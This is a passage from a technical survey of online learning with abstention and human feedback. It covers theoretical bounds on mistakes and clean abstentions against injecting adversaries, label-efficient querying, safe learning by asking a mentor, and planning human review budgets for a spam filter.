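Their class is again a tree. With a million rounds, each point has 1,000 children. The true rule assigns + to the points on one path down from the root and − to everything else. An oblivious adversary chooses the path at random and divides the sequence into 1,000 rows of 1,000 rounds. In the first row, every input is a random child of the root. In the second, every input is a random child of the root's + child, and so on down the path. The adversary then picks one row at random and makes its distribution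 the clean one, so all the other rows are injected.

In each row, exactly one of the 1,000 children is +. Until the + child has appeared, any new child is + with probability at least 1/1,000, so answering − is wrong with at least that probability, and answering + is usually much worse. Abstaining has a similar expected penalty, because the clean row looks just like the others and an abstention falls in it with probability 1/1,000.

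On average, about 433 rounds per row are risky in this way, or 433,000 in the whole sequence. Each adds at least 1/1,000 to the expected error, whatever the learner does. The expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions is therefore at least about 433, and this lower bound grows in proportion to √T. The bound doesn't apply to a learner that knows the clean distribution, because it can recognise the clean row and abstain without penalty in all the others.

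Yu and Blanchard prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force any learner that doesn't know the distribution to make at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected clean abstentions. Such a learner therefore can't guarantee both a logarithmic number of mistakes and only a few clean abstentions.

### Guessing which rounds were clean

The methods described so far work only for classes with a convenient geometry. Also in February 2026, Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, against oblivious adversaries. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, tries every guess about which inputs were clean.

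The algorithm runs an enormous number of weak learners, one for each set of rounds of limited size and each way of labelling them. Each weak learner treats its rounds as clean and uses their inputs to estimate shattering probabilities. Most weak learners have the wrong rounds or labels, but one has exactly the earliest clean rounds with their true labels. Its estimates are good, so it makes at most on the order of d² log T mistakes and abstains on only a small share of clean inputs.

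AbstainBoost has to do almost as well as this weak learner without knowing which one it is. The standard ways of combining experts don't control mistakes and abstentions at the same time. AbstainBoost first drops every weak learner that has made more than a fixed number of mistakes. Any remaining weak learner that has made thousands of predictions must have been right on nearly all of them. AbstainBoost therefore ignores each weak learner's early predictions and follows the majority if enough weak learners still predict. If too few do, it passes the decision to another layer, which requires fewer predictions. It abstains if no layer decides.

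For any α from 0 to 1/3, this gives

- mistakes of order T^(3α);
- expected clean abstentions of order d²·(log T)^(5/3)·T^(1−α).

At α = 1/4, both bounds grow like T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 for a million rounds. But for d = 3, the other factors in the second bound come to about 716, so that bound is far larger than the number of rounds. Even ignoring the unspecified constant, it falls below T only at about 10¹⁴ rounds. The result's importance is theoretical. It shows that a finite VC dimension is enough to make both kinds of error a vanishing share of the rounds, even if the learner doesn't know the distribution. A wide gap remained between T^(3/4) and the lower bound of √T.

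### A potential built from the history

Blanchard and colleagues closed this gap in November 2026 with a learner that applies the weighted potential from the known-distribution case directly to the labelled history, without trying to identify the clean rounds.

Call a set of positions in the history free if hypotheses in H can label these positions in every possible way while keeping all the labels outside the set. A free set has at most d positions. The history potential of a history S is

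Θ(S) = the sum of β^|U| over all free sets U,

where |U| is the number of positions in U. The empty set is always free and contributes 1. The parameter β is now small, for instance 0.004, whereas in the known-distribution case it could be as large as T. Nothing in the formula depends on the length of the history, so copies can't dilute it. In the example with 9,900 copies, 99 single positions remain free.

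The learner uses the same three-quarters rule as with a known distribution. It compares the current potential with the potential after adding the new input to the history, once as a + example and once as a − example. After every round, not only after a mistake, it adds the input with its true label to the history.

In the interval example, if the learner has seen n different inputs, all labelled −, then every single position and every pair of neighbours is free, so the potential is 1 + nβ + (n − 1)β². If a new input between two earlier ones were +, it would show where the interval is, and the potential would be only 1 + 3β + 3β². At β = 0.004, the learner abstains on such an input if it has seen at most 87 others. Once it has seen more, a + would lower the potential by more than a quarter, so the learner answers −.

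The limit on mistakes follows from how the potential can change. A free set in the longer history either leaves out the new position, in which case it was free before, or includes it. In the second case, removing the new position gives an old free set with 1/β times the weight. Adding an example therefore multiplies the potential by at most 1 + β. A mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4. The potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, so after M mistakes

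1 ≤ (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^(T−M).

At β = 0.004, each mistake requires about 72 rounds of growth, so the learner can make at most about 13,700 mistakes in a million rounds. This limit holds on every run, against any adversary.

### Why clean abstentions are rare

The bound on clean abstentions has a three-step proof, which needs the adversary to be oblivious.

The potential doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so we can remove any example from the history, present it again at the end, and check whether the learner would abstain. If it would, we call the example's original position bad.

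**Few positions are bad.** If the learner abstains on a replayed example, the potential is large with either label. As in the known-distribution case, this is possible only if many free sets contain the example's position. More exactly, the free sets that contain it must make up at least a share of about β/2 of the whole potential. Each free set has at most d positions, so the shares of all positions add up to at most d. There are therefore at most

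B = 2d(1 + 2β)(1 + β)/β

bad positions, however long the history is and whatever the adversary has injected. For d = 3 and β = 0.004, B is about 1,518.

The adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance, and the clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so all orders of the clean inputs are equally likely. Each of the first i clean inputs is therefore equally likely to have come last among them, so the ith clean input is in a bad position with probability at most B/i.

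The last step uses only the random order of the clean inputs. Blanchard and colleagues note that the adversary may even choose these inputs, provided they arrive in random order.

Adding up these probabilities, with each capped at 1, gives the following bounds for d = 3 and a million rounds.

| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected clean abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | about 1,400 | about 78,000 |
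| 0.004 | about 13,700 | about 11,400 |
| 0.04 | about 120,000 | about 1,600 |

With a known distribution, the same class and length give at most 144 mistakes and two expected clean abstentions. In that setting, allowing a few dozen more mistakes made clean abstentions a hundred times rarer, whereas with an unknown distribution, cutting them to a seventh multiplies the limit on mistakes by about nine.

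### More weight for older examples

The sum of B/i over all clean rounds grows like B·log T, and the lower bound has no such logarithm. To remove it, Blanchard and colleagues let the weight of an example grow with its age. An example that arrived a rounds ago has weight

β·(1 + aβ/d)

instead of β, and the weight of a free set is the product of the weights of its positions. For d = 3 and a million rounds, with β = √(d/T), or about 0.0017, the weight of an example doubles after 1,732 rounds. Old uncertainties now contribute more to the potential, so the learner has more reason to risk a prediction that would resolve them.

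The proof swaps examples instead of only replaying them. Suppose that a late clean input makes the learner abstain, and exchange it with a much earlier clean one. In the older position it has a larger weight, so the free sets that contain it make up a larger share of the potential. All these shares still add up to at most d, so few of the possible orders can lead to such an abstention. The probability of abstaining on the ith clean input falls from order d/(βi) to order (d/(βi))² + d/i, and the expected total is at most a constant times

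d/β + d·log(1 + βT/d).

The drawback is that the potential can grow about twice as fast, which roughly doubles the bound on mistakes. If β is proportional to T^(α−1), with 0 ≤ α < 1, the learner makes O(T^α) mistakes on every run and abstains on clean inputs O(d·T^(1−α)) times in expectation. At β = √(d/T), both bounds are O(√(dT)).

### How closely the bounds match

To show that the dependence on d is also right, Blanchard and colleagues extend the tree argument to d separate trees that share the same hidden clean row. If a learner keeps its expected clean abstentions to at most A, where A is between 1 and T/32, some oblivious adversary forces at least

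(1/1024) · min{dT/A, T}

expected mistakes. It follows that the expected number of mistakes and clean abstentions together is at least √(dT)/1024 for some class of VC dimension d. The upper and lower bounds therefore grow at the same rate in both d and T, along the whole range of tradeoffs.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are much further apart. For d = 3 and T = 1,000,000, √(dT) is about 1,732. At β = √(d/T), the age-weighted learner makes at most about 11,900 mistakes, and its expected number of clean abstentions is at most about 1,750 times an unspecified constant. The lower bound on the combined error is about 1.7.

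Most of this discrepancy comes from rounding in the lower-bound proof. Applying the direct count used above for one tree to three trees, with 577 children per point and 577 rows, gives a combined error of at least about 750. That is still five times what a learner with a known distribution can guarantee. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap to 11,900 a better algorithm could close.

### When abstaining hides the label

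Under censored feedback, the filter could run the same algorithm using only the examples whose labels it saw, but then its own decisions would determine which examples enter the history. The clean inputs in that history would no longer be in random order, so the last step of the proof would fail.

Blanchard and colleagues' learner instead stores every input without its label. As with a known distribution, it uses labels only after mistakes, so it doesn't need them from rounds where it abstains. Its potential counts the sets of past inputs that the current version space shatters.

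The version space now depends on the order in which the clean inputs arrived. The proof must therefore cover all possible version spaces, which grow quickly in number as mistakes increase. To limit the number of version spaces, the learner restores the full class H at regular intervals. For d = 3, T = 1,000,000 rounds and β = √(d/T), it does this about every 24,000 rounds. Each restart causes some extra mistakes, but not enough to change the rate. The bound on mistakes in this example is about 24,100, roughly twice the bound for full feedback.

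The expected number of clean abstentions is at most a constant times d/β + d·(log 2T)³. At a million rounds, the second term is about 9,200 and the first is 1,732. The second remains larger until about 170 million rounds and is negligible for very long sequences. This method learns only from its mistakes, so a learner that sees a label only when it abstains would need a different one.

### Adversaries that react to clean inputs

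A spammer who can see the filter's ordinary mail may base the next attack on it. The injected inputs would then change if the clean inputs came in a different order, so a proof cannot reorder the clean inputs while keeping the injected ones fixed. The argument with attackable inputs avoids this problem, but it works only for classes with suitable witnesses.

For other classes, the known guarantees again rely on guessing a bank of clean inputs. An adaptive adversary could steer the version space towards one on which the bank gives misleading estimates. Yu and Blanchard prevent this by changing the version space only after a mistake. A good weak learner makes few mistakes, so a small number l of labelled examples always determines its version space. If there are not too many such version spaces, a bank of moderate size gives good estimates for all of them at once.

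The reduction dimension measures how many different sets of labellings can arise when the hypotheses in a class H must fit some labelled examples. For any n inputs, each choice of at most l labelled examples determines one such set, which contains every labelling that the hypotheses fitting those examples give the n inputs. The class has l-reduction dimension D if, for every n ≥ D and every choice of the n inputs, at most n^D different sets arise. This resembles the standard fact that a class of VC dimension d gives n inputs at most about n^d different labellings, but it counts sets of labellings instead of single ones.

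For thresholds, any labelled examples leave an interval in which the true threshold may lie. Only the positions of the interval's two ends among the n inputs matter, so there are at most (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 sets, plus the empty one for contradictory labels. This total is below n³ for every n ≥ 3, so a reduction dimension of 3 is enough for every l. For linear separators in p dimensions, Yu and Blanchard prove that the reduction dimension is O(p²l).

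AbstainBoost then has nearly the same guarantee as against an oblivious adversary, with mistakes of order T^(3α). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to T^α, mainly by making two changes. They describe each candidate by a short list of shattered groups of inputs instead of a whole bank, which leaves far fewer candidates, and they replace the layers of majority votes with a single set of weights. The learner abstains if the candidates that predict + and those that predict − each hold only a small share of the weight. After an abstention, it raises the weights of the candidates that did predict, which requires no label. After a prediction, it halves the weights of those that were wrong. With guessed labels for the candidates' own mistakes, the method therefore also works under censored feedback.

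If D is the reduction dimension for l of order d log T, the learner makes O(T^α + d²D·(log T)⁴) mistakes and O(d²D·T^(1−α)·(log T)⁴) expected clean abstentions. For linear separators in p dimensions, this becomes

- O(T^α + p⁵·(log T)⁵) mistakes;
- O(p⁵·T^(1−α)·(log T)⁵) expected clean abstentions.

The bound's dependence on T is optimal up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. Even in the plane, p⁵·(log T)⁵ is about 16 million for a million rounds, so the bound is uninformative for sequences of that length. Blanchard and colleagues used the language models GPT 5.6 Pro and GPT 6 Astra to improve parts of the proofs for adaptive adversaries and for censored feedback, and report verifying the results themselves.

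For classes of finite VC dimension that have neither a small reduction dimension nor suitable robust witnesses, it is not known whether a learner that doesn't know the distribution can keep both kinds of error to a vanishing share of the rounds against an adaptive adversary. If the adversary is oblivious, a learner can keep errors on these classes to order √(dT).

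## Systems that see the right answer only when they ask (1997–2026)

The learner that Blanchard and colleagues designed for censored feedback learns only from its mistakes. Under feedback on request, where abstaining means asking a person, a learner cannot learn from its mistakes or even count them, because nobody checks its predictions and a misfiled message looks just like a correctly filed one. This is a problem for learners that risk mistakes, but not for KWIK learners, which never make any.

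If a single 20-bit pattern marks a message as junk, a filter that lets everything through until it learns the pattern makes only one mistake with full feedback. If feedback comes only on request and the filter doesn't request it, a spammer can send the same pattern every day without the filter detecting it. Methods that keep to a mistake budget also fail here, because they need feedback to detect the mistakes that make them more cautious.

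### Asking at random

Helmbold and Panizza's *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (1997) introduced label-efficient prediction, a model of this problem. The learner has N rules, one of which is always right, and decides on each round whether to request the label. Requesting the label works like abstaining, because the learner can wait for the answer before it acts. A wrong prediction therefore counts as a mistake only if the learner did not request the label.

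A learner that asks whenever the remaining rules disagree makes no mistakes but may need N − 1 questions. Helmbold and Panizza show that a learner can't ask many fewer questions without letting its expected number of mistakes grow with the number of rounds, T. An adversary can repeat an input on which one rule answers + and all the others answer −. If the learner is sure to ask eventually, the adversary makes the true label −, so the question eliminates only one rule. If there is some chance that the learner never asks, the adversary makes the true label +, and the expected number of mistakes grows for as long as the sequence continues.

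The learner's questions must also be unpredictable. If the filter asks about every hundredth disputed message, a spammer can send junk in between. The learner can instead ask with a fixed probability p on every disagreement and otherwise follow the majority. Over T rounds, it then asks at most Q = pT questions on average.

Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner asks with probability p, and the answer eliminates at least half of the rules. Before each such question, it makes 1/p − 1 mistakes on average. After log₂ N halvings only one rule is left, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

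(1/p − 1)·log₂ N = (T − Q)·log₂ N / Q.

The learner can do better by adjusting p to the vote. If only one rule in a thousand disagrees with the rest and turns out to be right, a single question eliminates 99.9% of the rules, so the learner can afford to ask less often. To keep the expected number of mistakes at or below M, Helmbold and Panizza use the probability

p(r) = log N / (log N + M·log(1/r)),

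where r is the minority's share of the rules. For a million rules and M = 208, the learner asks about 9% of the time on an even split and about 1% of the time when one rule in a thousand disagrees.

For a million rules and a million messages, the bounds on the expected number of mistakes are as follows.

| Questions, on average | Lower bound | Fixed probability | Probability adjusted to the vote |
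|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 222 | about 19,900 | about 3,220 |
| 10,000 | 22 | about 1,970 | about 208 |
| 100,000 | 2 | about 180 | about 14 |

For learners that follow the majority when they don't ask, the lower bound is 2T/(9Q). The adversary divides the sequence into 3Q blocks and assigns each block a rule that answers + throughout that block and − everywhere else. It then picks one of these rules at random as the true rule. A learner that asks Q questions on average has at most a one-third chance of asking during the true rule's block. If it doesn't ask then, it makes T/(3Q) mistakes in that block.

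All these figures assume a limit only on the average number of questions. Helmbold and Panizza also found the best strategy for a learner that can ask at most Q times. This strategy depends on how many rules, rounds and questions are left, and its expected number of mistakes is exactly proportional to T − Q. Their recurrence gives the following values for four rules and a million rounds.

| Questions allowed | Expected mistakes in the worst case |
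|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 |
| 1 | about 500,000 |
| 2 | about 250,000 |
| 3 | 0 |

If the system can ask only one question, the adversary splits the rules two against two. Either answer leaves two rules that can disagree for the rest of the sequence. Three questions are enough to eliminate three rules one by one.

### When no rule is always right

Often no simple rule gives the right label every time. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a small device, such as a smart speaker, that handles easy requests itself and sends hard ones to a large model on a server. The device's own model may never be good enough for some requests, so the device will always have to send those to the server. It learns the right answer only for the requests it sends.

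Their learner therefore chooses among N candidates, each of which may abstain. The benchmark is the candidate that abstains least among those that make no mistakes on the whole sequence. Suppose one candidate refers 50,000 of a million messages and makes no mistakes, while another refers 20,000 but makes three mistakes. The first is the benchmark, and a learner that refers 60,000 messages has 10,000 excess abstentions. Gangrade and colleagues assume that one of the candidates always abstains, so an error-free candidate always exists.

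The algorithm treats each input as follows.

1. If all remaining candidates abstain, abstain.
2. Otherwise, abstain with probability p, see the label, and delete every candidate that gave a different label. Candidates that abstained stay.
3. If the random draw does not call for a question, give any label that a remaining candidate proposes.

Excess abstentions can occur only in step 2, so their expected number is at most pT. For the mistakes, consider a single faulty candidate. Each time it is wrong, the learner asks with probability p and deletes it, so on average it can cause at most 1/p − 1 mistakes before it goes. At most N − 1 candidates are faulty, and the expected total is therefore at most

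(N − 1)·(1/p − 1).

With p = T^(−μ), the learner makes on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess abstentions. For T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing mistakes from 1,000 to 100 raises excess abstentions from 1,000 to 10,000.

The number of candidates, N, also matters. With ten candidates and p = 1%, this calculation gives at most 891 expected mistakes and 10,000 expected extra questions. The published theorem bounds mistakes with high probability instead of on average, and at 95% confidence its limit is about 53,900. If the input-label pairs are independent draws from one distribution, another version of the algorithm has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of N. Its constants are so large that, over a million rounds, it improves on the simple bound on expected mistakes only above about 2,400 candidates.

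Gangrade and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve the dependence on T. Suppose the same input arrives on every round, one candidate abstains on it and the other answers +. If + is always right, every question is unnecessary. If the label is instead − on one round in 2,000, at random, the candidate that answers + makes about 500 mistakes in a million rounds, and the abstaining candidate becomes the benchmark. A learner that asks only 1,000 times on average in the first case has a fair chance of never seeing a − in the second. The theorem shows that it must make at least 183 mistakes on average in the second case. In general, the product of the two errors must grow at least as fast as T.

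They tested the version for random inputs on two datasets, with 600 candidates for each. One was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where a question returned the true label. The other contained readings from 16 gas sensors. The candidates used only eight of the sensors, and a question returned the answer of a model that used all 16.

All 600 candidates made mistakes, so the researchers relaxed the deletion rule. They dropped a candidate only when its observed mistakes exceeded a small share of the questions asked, plus an allowance for chance. With p = 1/√T, the learner abstained about as often as the candidate with the fewest mistakes, or less, and made few extra mistakes relative to T. In runs of 500 rounds, it did nearly as well as the best candidates chosen in hindsight. These experiments support the method for ordinary data, but they did not include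 an adversary or human reviewers.

### Asking operators what they meant

For a related reason, AI safety researchers proposed that systems ask people questions. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that an AI system has to learn what its operators want from examples, and that examples often fit more than one goal. They call the task of noticing such cases and asking about them "inductive ambiguity identification".

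Taylor and colleagues use an old story, which they call a parable, about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks in the photographs stood in sunshine and all the American tanks under clouds, and it had learned to recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would notice the lack of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about it.

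They took from KWIK learning the idea of treating disagreement between plausible hypotheses as a sign of ambiguity. A system with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would abstain on a bright photograph of an American tank, and the operator's label would rule out the brightness hypothesis. They also wanted a comparably strict guarantee: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." KWIK learning offers this under suitable conditions, with a limited number of questions and without assuming that future inputs resemble the training data. Avoiding that assumption matters if, as in their example, the Soviets start disguising tanks once the system is in use.

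MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk for a general audience, works through the same problem and also starts from KWIK learning.

Taylor and colleagues name two main obstacles: efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets or low-dimensional linear rules, and one of the hypotheses must be correct. Szita and Szepesvári's extension tolerates some deviation from the class, but even for linear rules the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

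The need for a correct hypothesis is a serious weakness. If all the system's hypotheses rely on brightness, they agree about the bright American tank, and the system is confidently wrong without asking. The algorithm of Gangrade and colleagues partly addresses this. Because one of its candidates always abstains, it keeps asking about a random share of inputs even when all the other candidates agree. The answers would eventually eliminate every candidate that relies on brightness, and if only the abstaining candidate were left, the system would abstain on everything. But it would first make some mistakes, so it doesn't provide the strict guarantee the agenda requires.

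Labels may also be a slow way to resolve ambiguity, since one answer about the intended category could replace many answers about single examples. The wiki article *inductive ambiguity* imagines a person who receives the tank photographs and asks, in words or with new pictures, which of several categories was meant. The article notes that this resembles learning a boundary from as few labelled examples as possible but isn't obviously the same problem.

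### When one mistake may be irreparable

A few hundred mistakes may be acceptable for a mail filter but not for a surgical robot. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, studies an agent for which a single error may do irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk in each of a million rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

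The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current situation. The agent never observes the risks, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds. Because regret compares the agent with the mentor, the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is reckless.

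This goal is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections and choose the safe action in each independently, so an agent learns nothing about a section until it asks there. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section and a small risk in the middle.

With 10,000 sections, the wrong action can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions on random inputs and asks the mentor 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and about 900,000 inputs fall in them. The agent guesses wrong on about half of these, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. As T grows, the number of sections can be set so that any agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of rounds on which it asks shrinks toward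 zero.

Two assumptions make the goal achievable. The first is that the mentor's rule comes from a known class that a learner could handle if mistakes were harmless. Finite Littlestone dimension is enough. Finite VC dimension is also enough if the adversary can choose only the distribution of each input, and the density of that distribution is at most a fixed multiple of the uniform density. The impossibility proof does not meet this condition because it uses more and more sections, so no single finite bound holds for the dimensions of all its classes.

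The other assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, if the agent uses the mentor's action for x′ on the input x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L·‖x − x′‖, where L is a fixed number and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs.

The algorithm combines two kinds of question.

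1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and use the answer to update a standard online learner.
2. Otherwise, let that learner propose an action.
3. Look for an earlier input on which the agent asked about an unfamiliar situation and the mentor chose the proposed action. If none is close enough, ask. If there is one, take the proposed action.

The random questions keep the number of wrong proposals low. The comparison with earlier inputs limits the harm from each wrong proposal, because the system acts on it only if the mentor chose the same action in a very similar situation.

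*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler analysis that works with any standard learner. The agent asks at random in a share Q/T of all rounds and shows the learner only those rounds. A learner that makes at most D mistakes under full feedback, where D is the Littlestone dimension, therefore makes at most D mistakes on them. Its predictions are equally good on the other rounds on average, so its expected total is at most D·T/Q mistakes.

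For example, a controller reads a pressure between 0 and 1 and opens or closes a valve. The mentor's rule is one of a million thresholds, so D = 19, and L = 1. With 100,000 random questions in a million rounds, the learner makes at most 190 wrong proposals on average. The controller treats a reading as familiar if it lies within 0.0001 of a suitable earlier one. At most 10,000 readings between 0 and 1 can all be more than 0.0001 apart, so for the two actions together this test adds at most 20,000 questions, plus at most 190 where the proposal was wrong. Each wrong action that goes ahead adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most 1.9%, and the controller asks about 120,000 questions.

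Asking only at random would leave up to 190 wrong actions, with no limit on the harm from any of them. Plaut and colleagues show that some assumption like local generalization is necessary, since without it the agent might have to avoid every mistake. Whether the assumption is realistic depends on how the system describes its inputs. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, spots of 3.0 and 3.1 mm are close in size but carry different risks. The researchers reply that a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. They add that the agent doesn't need to know L or the full description, only how far the current input is from earlier ones. But if its measure of distance doesn't reflect the jump, the guarantee no longer applies.

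The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of input features n increases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 analysis gives T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions over T rounds and a total extra risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million rounds, that means about 31,600 questions and a risk of 3% with one feature, but 534,000 questions and a risk of 53% with ten. In the 2024 paper, the risk declined somewhat faster, but the method required more questions, about 100,000 with one feature.

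In both analyses so far, later inputs may depend on the agent's actions, but the mentor is judged on the same inputs as the agent, so an action doesn't count against the agent for leading it into worse situations. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in an environment where its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt. The 2025 paper proves that it can, under similar assumptions, even if there are infinitely many possible situations. As T grows, the shortfall between the agent's total reward and the mentor's and the number of questions both become negligible relative to T. In this comparison, the agent and the mentor start from the same situation and each follows its own path, so if a self-driving car crashes on the first day, the rewards it misses afterwards count against it.

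Another approach lets the agent reason about many possible worlds at once. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes such an agent, which hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation risky. Over time, it does nearly as well as the best mentor, and its own optimising does not cause any given simple event until a mentor has caused it. The agent is idealised, and the paper leaves it to future work to find a version that a computer can run.

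*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Abstaining is safe but reveals nothing, as under censored feedback, and acting can do unlimited harm. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that similar situations have similar outcomes, so it explores only near what it knows. When inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, its average loss per round, compared with the best choices, approaches zero. No algorithm can guarantee this if all inputs are far from anything familiar, because the agent then can't explore safely.

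### Planning ten thousand reviews

Suppose a company expects a million messages next year and can pay for 10,000 human reviews, or about 167 hours at one minute each. Its filter has a million candidate rules. The number of mistakes the company should expect depends on facts the designer has to establish before choosing an algorithm.

When the labels arrive makes the largest difference. If users report every misfiled message immediately, feedback is full, and for any class of a million rules the filter can limit itself to one mistake and at most 1,413 mistakes and referrals together. If nobody reports errors, the recurrence of Helmbold and Panizza implies that an adversary can force at least

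(T − Q)/(Q + 2)

expected mistakes on a class such as the singletons, whenever Q is at most N − 2. With 10,000 reviews, that is 99 mistakes. Reports that arrive a month late are still useful, but a spammer can exploit the same error throughout that month.

If the reviews are the only source of labels, the asking probability that adjusts to the vote limits expected mistakes to about 208 and uses 10,000 reviews on average. A strict limit on reviews needs a safety margin. With a fixed probability of 0.95%, the filter asks at most 9,500 times on average and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing more than 10,000 reviews. This margin raises the bound on mistakes only from about 1,970 to 2,080. The plan also depends on the traffic forecast. If two million messages arrive and the company spreads the same 10,000 reviews over all of them, the bound roughly doubles.

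Who chooses the inputs also matters. If all messages are drawn independently from one distribution and the rules are thresholds, a filter that asks about every disputed message makes no mistakes and needs only about 28 reviews on average. A spammer who knows about this policy could use up all 10,000 reviews by sending 10,000 disputed messages. If the filter asks about only 1% of disputed messages, the spammer would have to send about a million.

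If the class contains the truth and has at most 10,001 rules, the company can ask about every disagreement and make no mistakes. If the class doesn't contain the truth, the guarantee of Gangrade and colleagues covers only referrals beyond those made by the best error-free candidate. If that candidate refers 5% of messages, the filter may need 50,000 reviews in addition to the random ones. The company can estimate this share beforehand on a sample of labelled messages.

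Reviewer errors cause similar problems, but the relaxed deletion rule from the 2021 experiments can tolerate some of them. If the rule allows mistakes on 1% of questions, it keeps a candidate that has been contradicted up to 14 times in 1,000 reviews. The researchers introduced the rule for imperfect candidates and did not prove a guarantee for it.

Reviewers' time also limits how far such a plan can grow. Liaw and Plaut warn that having a human supervisor for every system may become impractical as more systems are deployed. A hundred filters with 10,000 reviews each would take almost 17,000 hours of reading.

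Finally, the designer needs to know whether errors can be repaired. Someone can move a misfiled message back to the inbox, so a bound of 208 mistakes may be acceptable. For the valve controller, 10,000 questions in a million decisions are too few. The bound on the extra risk stays above 100%, and so guarantees nothing, however the designer divides the questions between random checks and unfamiliar readings. If the controller made only 10,000 decisions, the same number of questions would be enough to check every one.
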